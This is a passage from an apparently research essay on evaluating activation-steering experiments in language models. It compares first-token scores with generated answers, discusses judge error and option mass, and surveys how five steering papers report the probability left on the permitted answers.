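*My Answer is C* provides much of the evidence that first-token scores misrepresent text answers. It compared the two on 414 survey questions about public issues, each in ten option orders. The first-token choice differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused many but not all of the mismatches. On MMLU, the 7B model's written answers were also more accurate than its first-token choices (41.0% against 34.9%).

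When one of the prompts included a sample question with the answer "C", the 70B model's first-token choice became C about 85% of the time, while its written answers stayed more evenly spread. An example added to keep a model in format can therefore bias the first-token score.

These models date from 2023, and the larger ones already showed fewer mismatches between the first-token choice and the written answer. Better instruction-following may have reduced the mismatch further for short, direct answers. But many newer models reason before they answer, and Karmakar and Chatterjee point out that a first-token probability, renormalised or not, does not measure the answer such a model eventually gives.

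Recent steering results also support reading the generated text. Raj found that settings chosen on two-option questions carried over unevenly to open-ended replies. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) treats multiple choice as a convenient testbed but adds open-ended tests, because in real use steering has to persist throughout a response.

### Errors made by the classifier

Classifying text replaces one source of error with another. *My Answer is C* reports how accurately five classifiers identified the option that a reply had chosen:

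| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 35% |
| Matching fixed strings | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, four examples | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

Current models are much better judges than an untrained Mistral 7B, but the table shows that a good classifier needs little labelled data. It also shows that a poor classifier could make more mistakes than the first-token score it replaces.

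If the judge's error rates stay the same across steering strengths, the measured effect shrinks. For example, if the judge mislabels 10% of A replies and 10% of other replies, a true rise in A from 40% to 60% appears as a rise from 42% to 58%. Errors that grow with strength can produce a measured effect where there is none. If the true rate of A stays at 40% but steering garbles the other replies so much that the judge labels 30% of them as A instead of 10%, the measured rate rises from 42% to 54%. Researchers therefore need to check the judge on steered replies, especially at high strengths.

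*What Does Activation Steering Control?* used three language models to judge each of 918 replies and took the median of their ratings. Two people then labelled 180 of the replies without knowing which came from steered models, and a third person settled disagreements. The sample included every combination of model and behaviour and every steering strength.

Another safeguard is to add a test that needs no judge. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) mainly uses judged text, but also has steered models choose between two answers to TruthfulQA questions and takes the letter with the higher logit. The two tests complement each other because a biased judge can't affect the letter test, while reading the text reveals drift that the letter test can miss. Reporting M would make the letter test stronger.

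### Reporting three outcomes

Researchers who have only first-token probabilities can still report a third outcome, a reply that begins with neither A nor B. In the worked example at a strength of 2, 34% of replies would begin with A, 3% with B and 63% with something else. These figures come from the same pass as the log-ratio, and a reader can use them to calculate M, q and the log-ratio.

The alternative is to report log M and log q side by side, since their changes add up to the change in log P(A). As steering strength increases from 0 to 2, log q rises by 0.41 and log M falls by 0.96, so log P(A) falls by 0.56, allowing for rounding. Steering made A more likely relative to B, but the loss of format lowered log P(A) by more than this raised it.

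*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar division for unsteered models, separating errors in which the model fails to enter "answer mode" from errors in which it enters answer mode but picks the wrong candidate. The paper argues that the two need different remedies, since the first is a problem with following the format and the second is a problem with finding the right information. For a steered model, a fall in M would suggest trying a lower steering strength or another layer, while no change in q would suggest that the vector doesn't represent the behaviour.

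The three-outcome version is easier to average than log M. Each outcome's mean over the test set is the expected share of replies in that category, and the three means add up to one. The mean of log M can be misleading because one extreme question can dominate it. If M is 1 on 99 questions and 10⁻¹⁰ on the last, the mean of log M is −0.23, the same as if M were about 0.79 on every question. The median and the number of questions below a stated threshold are safer summaries of log M.

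A small sample of generated replies at each strength is enough to divide "other" roughly into refusals, answers in other words and nonsense.

### Matching the method to the question

Comparing vectors also requires a rule for setting their strengths, because steering more strongly can improve the log-ratio of almost any vector that works at all. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares directions at strengths with equal side effects, measured by KL divergence on neutral sentences. Its KL limits are between 0.0013 and 0.0028, so the average probability of any fixed set of tokens on those sentences can change by at most about 0.04. The paper warns that equal side effects on neutral text need not mean equal disruption of the task.

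Limiting how much M can fall on the test questions themselves would address drift more directly. Researchers would then compare each vector at its best strength within that limit. Raj's results with limits on lost accuracy suggest leaving some room for error. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings kept both their effect and their accuracy on new questions, compared with 72.7% at 3 points. Part of the difference is probably statistical noise, because a setting failed if the lower end of its confidence interval crossed the limit. Even so, researchers who choose strengths by M should measure M again on questions not used to choose them.

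| Research question | Main score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vector change the model's internal preference between two answers? | Log-ratio, with and without a prefill | M at each scored position, and results with the letters reassigned |
| What will users see if the model can write freely? | Generated replies, sorted into A, B and other | What "other" contains, and the judge's error rate on steered replies |
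| What will users see if the product permits only A or B? | Renormalised share for single-token answers, or constrained replies for longer ones | M, as a warning that the model would otherwise have written something else |
| Which of several vectors works best? | Change in the log-ratio at the best strength within a shared limit on lost M | All three outcomes for each vector on the same new questions |

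## How often steering papers report the probability left on the answers

A brief search found no survey of how often steering papers report the probability left on the answers, so there is no reliable rate for the field. A small sample can still show how researchers handle the problem, if readers know how the papers were chosen.

The five papers below, dated 2023 to 2026, all alter a language model's activations and take their main scores from the probabilities of permitted answers. Four are closely related because three use the steering method from the fourth, the original study of contrastive activation addition (CAA) by Rimsky and colleagues. The fifth, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, is included because it checks option mass. The sample excludes papers that judge steering only from generated text, because they have no fixed answers that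 could lose probability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) is a thesis that presents a longer version of the work by Braun and colleagues, so it isn't a separate entry.

| Paper | Score | Option mass under steering | What it excludes | Generated text | Public materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimsky and colleagues | Average probability of the matching letter | Not mentioned | High strengths, for poor text quality | Yes, rated by GPT-4 | Code |
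| Tan and colleagues | Log-ratio and its slope | Appendix caveat, no figures | Nothing for leaving the format | No | Code and data |
| Braun and colleagues | Change in log-ratio | Not mentioned | Nothing for leaving the format | No | No link in the paper |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Probabilities of Yes and No | Not mentioned | High strengths, for the shape of the score | No | Third-party steering library |
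| Davaripour | Renormalised share and answer flips | Part of the acceptance rule | Steered outputs that lose too much option mass | No | Dataset |

Three of the five papers don't mention option mass, one includes a caveat about it in an appendix, and one uses it to decide which results to count. None of the four CAA papers reports a value for option mass under steering. Only one of the five also examines generated text.

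These counts depend heavily on how the papers were chosen. Searching for option mass also turns up three studies, by Xu et al., Jang et al. and Farina et al., that all measure it or check whether the model stayed in format. Including them would raise the count of papers with such a check from one of five to four of eight.

The four CAA papers are not independent. All four take test questions from the same collection, published in 2022 by Anthropic researchers and others, and three use Llama 2 7B Chat. Even if the papers were a random sample, finding that none of the four reports the probability left on the answers would be compatible with a true reporting rate of up to about 53%, at the 95% confidence level.

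A proper survey could list every paper that cites CAA and scores permitted answers, then draw a hundred at random. Two people would separately check whether each paper, including its appendices and code, reports the probability left on the answers. This would estimate the share of papers that report it to within about 10 percentage points.

### No mention, a caveat or a rule

A paper that doesn't mention option mass may still guard against some of the same damage. Rimsky and colleagues first tried a wider range of steering strengths, then narrowed it after finding that large ones made the open-ended text worse. Both GPT-4 and human readers noticed the decline. The narrower range probably kept the worst cases of format collapse out of their results. But their open-ended prompts had no lettered options, so the replies can't show whether a steered model would still pick a letter when given two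 options.

Bigelow and colleagues also limited the strengths, but based the limit on the score itself. They tested 33 strengths between −10 and 10 and fitted their model to 29, the number left after dropping ±5 and ±10. They say they narrowed the range because belief in the concept stops changing steadily in one direction outside it.

The paper does not make clear whether it applied that rule to renormalised shares or raw probabilities, and the choice determines whether the rule guards against drift. In the worked example, applying the rule to the share of A would keep every steering strength, but applying it to the raw probability of A would exclude most of the drift.

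They also found that steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. They suggest that these models may represent beliefs non-linearly, or that the method of building the vectors may be flawed. If the score was a renormalised share, steering may instead have moved probability away from both answers about equally. Measuring option mass would show whether this happened or the vector did nothing.

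Tan and colleagues note that A and B consistently had the two highest logits, but their combined probability could still have been very low. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so the top two could together have a probability as low as about 0.00006. The actual figure was surely much higher, but a reader can't tell how much.

They also checked whether their results depended on the range of strengths, and found similar trends in steerability across several ranges. This is a useful test of the slope, but every version uses the log-ratio, so a fall in option mass would not have affected the comparison.

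Dierking and colleagues, whose fine-tuning study is outside the sample, include a much more informative caveat in their appendix. They warn that the probability on the two letters "varies widely between setups" and give figures from before and after training, so readers can judge which of the multiple-choice results to trust.

Davaripour's acceptance rule gives the strongest protection in the sample because it rejects any change of answer that comes with a large loss of option mass. But a strict rule can hide how common drift is unless the researcher also reports how many candidates failed the mass check. As a compromise, Jang and colleagues calculated their slopes with and without the questions on which the model left the format.

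### An early question about "Yes" and "No"

Readers of steering research asked about option mass early on. The LessWrong post *experiments in evaluating steering vectors* describes an attempt to score wedding-related steering vectors automatically. A steered GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, completed several prompts, and the larger GPT-3 judged whether each completion mentioned weddings. The score was the probability that GPT-3 gave to the token "Yes".

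A commenter wondered whether other tokens might complicate this and asked, "is most of the probability on Yes and No?" The author replied that the other tokens usually totaled less than 1% of the probability and linked to an image of the results.

The answer is reassuring about the score in the post. With an option mass above 0.99, the raw probability of "Yes" and its renormalised share differ by about 1% at most. The word "usually" allows for exceptions, perhaps on the strangest completions. But the figure describes GPT-3, which was not steered. The steered model was GPT-2 XL, which wrote free text with no permitted answers. The exchange is therefore evidence that people knew to ask about option mass, but it doesn't show how much of that mass survives steering.

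*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* also examined where steering moves probability in ordinary text. It compared token probabilities on about 500,000 tokens from 500 web documents to find out whether the wedding vector raised the probability of relevant words or improved the model's predictions in some spurious way. The same concern applies to multiple-choice tests, where the check is easier because the relevant tokens are known in advance.

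### Why the check is often missing

None of the papers in the sample explains why it does not report option mass, so the explanations below are hypotheses, some of which are easy to test.

Researchers often adopt a score from earlier work, which makes results comparable but also repeats the score's omissions. Braun and colleagues took the logit difference from Tan and colleagues, who describe it as standard practice in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. The multiple-choice test in *Don't Lose Focus* follows a protocol recommended in previous work. The forum post's idea of using the probability of "Yes" came from code by Ought, a research organisation.

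Inherited code is a less certain cause of the omission than inherited scores. Bigelow and colleagues used an open-source library to build and apply their vectors, but they don't say that they used it to calculate their scores. If shared code is the main cause, papers that share an evaluation script should nearly all report option mass or nearly all leave it out, and papers with their own scripts should vary more. A more direct test would be to add option mass to the default output of a popular library and see whether papers start to report it.

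**Scores that cancel option mass.** A researcher can calculate a log-ratio from two logits without applying the softmax function, so the program may never compute option mass. To calculate the renormalised share from full-vocabulary probabilities, a program has to divide by the sum of the two answers' probabilities, which is the option mass. Davaripour calculates the share this way and keeps the sum for the acceptance rule. If this explains why some papers don't report option mass, papers that use raw probabilities or calculate shares from them should report it more often than papers that use logits.

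Some definitions deliberately remove option mass. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* conditions every choice score on the reply beginning with a valid label. The probability that the reply begins this way is the option mass. This conditioning clearly defines relative support for the answers, and reporting the option mass as well would take one more column in a table.

A score that leaves out option mass can also affect how researchers describe their results. Braun and colleagues write that on about a third of questions the log-ratio moved the wrong way, "so the probability of the answer showing the desired behavior decreases". That holds for the renormalised share but not necessarily for the raw probability. Suppose steering raises the target answer from 0.10 to 0.40 and the other answer from 0.05 to 0.40. The log-ratio falls from 0.69 to 0, even though the target answer is four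 times as likely. Such a large rise in option mass is probably uncommon on prompts designed to get a letter, but the log-ratio alone can't rule it out.

Page limits are a poor explanation for leaving the check out altogether, though they could explain why it ends up in an appendix. Braun and colleagues have a short main text, but their appendices plot the activations for all 36 datasets. Tan and colleagues include layer-by-layer curves for four models. Either paper had room for one sentence giving the median option mass at the largest steering strength. Comparing short papers with longer versions of the same work, such as master's theses, would show whether extra space makes researchers more likely to report option mass.

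Researchers may check option mass once without steering, find that it is high, and not check again. The appendix caveat and the forum reply both fit this pattern, though neither proves it. The simplest test would be to ask researchers, since many may have made a check they never published.

Conference requirements don't prompt researchers to report the probability left on the answers. The checklist that Tan and colleagues completed for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has fifteen questions on matters such as error bars, computing resources and access to code, but none on whether a model's outputs were valid answers. That question would be too specific for a checklist covering all of machine learning, though a shared steering benchmark could require papers to report the probability.

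### What other researchers could recompute

If a study saved the right numbers, anyone can work out its option mass without running the model again.

| Saved for each question and strength | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Full-vocabulary probabilities of both answers | Exact option mass, by adding them |
| Raw probability of one answer, plus the log-ratio | Exact option mass, by dividing the probability by that answer's share |
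| Both logits, plus the log of the softmax sum | Exact option mass |
| Both logits only | No useful limit on option mass |
| Log-ratio or renormalised share only | No limit on option mass |

The rows for logits are easy to confuse. Suppose a file records a logit of 20 for A and 19 for B. The option mass is 0.92 if the log of the softmax sum is 20.4, but 0.03 if that log is 24. The log-ratio is 1 in both cases, and the option mass can't be computed from the two saved logits alone.

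Published averages can sometimes set a minimum for the average option mass, because the raw probability of the target answer can't exceed the option mass. For corrigibility, Rimsky and colleagues report an average score of 0.91 at a strength of 1 and 0.20 at a strength of −1. If these scores are raw probabilities, option mass must have averaged at least 0.91 at a strength of 1, but the minimum at −1 is only 0.20. If they are renormalised shares, as Tan and colleagues describe them, neither score sets a minimum.

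The public code for CAA, which Rimsky and colleagues say includes their pre-processing and evaluation scripts, should show how they calculated the score. If there are also saved files with the probabilities of both letters, adding them would give the option mass on each question.

Some studies save different scores for different experiments. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses average log-likelihoods per token for its tests of letter assignments, and normalised option probabilities for its analysis of layers and positions. Researchers could calculate the probability left on the answers if the paper's files hold a separate log-likelihood for each one-token answer, by converting these to probabilities and adding them up, but not if the files hold only the margins between answers.

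Where the files don't show the probability left on the answers, researchers can rerun the experiments, because all five studies in the sample used models with public weights. The original CAA tests would be the easiest to rerun. They require 1,050 passes through a 7-billion-parameter model (seven behaviours, 50 questions each, at three strengths), and building each vector took less than five minutes on one GPU. The full design used by Bigelow and colleagues is much larger, at 412,500 readings per model (five datasets, 33 strengths, 25 prompt lengths and 100 sequences each), some with 128 examples in the prompt. Using only the prompts without examples would reduce this to 16,500 readings and still cover every strength.

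A rerun's option mass is weak evidence about the published result unless the rerun closely matches the original. Rimsky and colleagues added their vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas Tan and colleagues describe adding it only at the last position, so one study's option mass can't substitute for the other's. The safest approach is to reproduce the published log-ratios or shares first, then calculate option mass from the same forward passes.

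Future studies can avoid this by saving the log of the softmax sum along with the two logits. For the roughly 280,000 readings that Tan and colleagues needed for their two main models, the extra column would take up about one megabyte.
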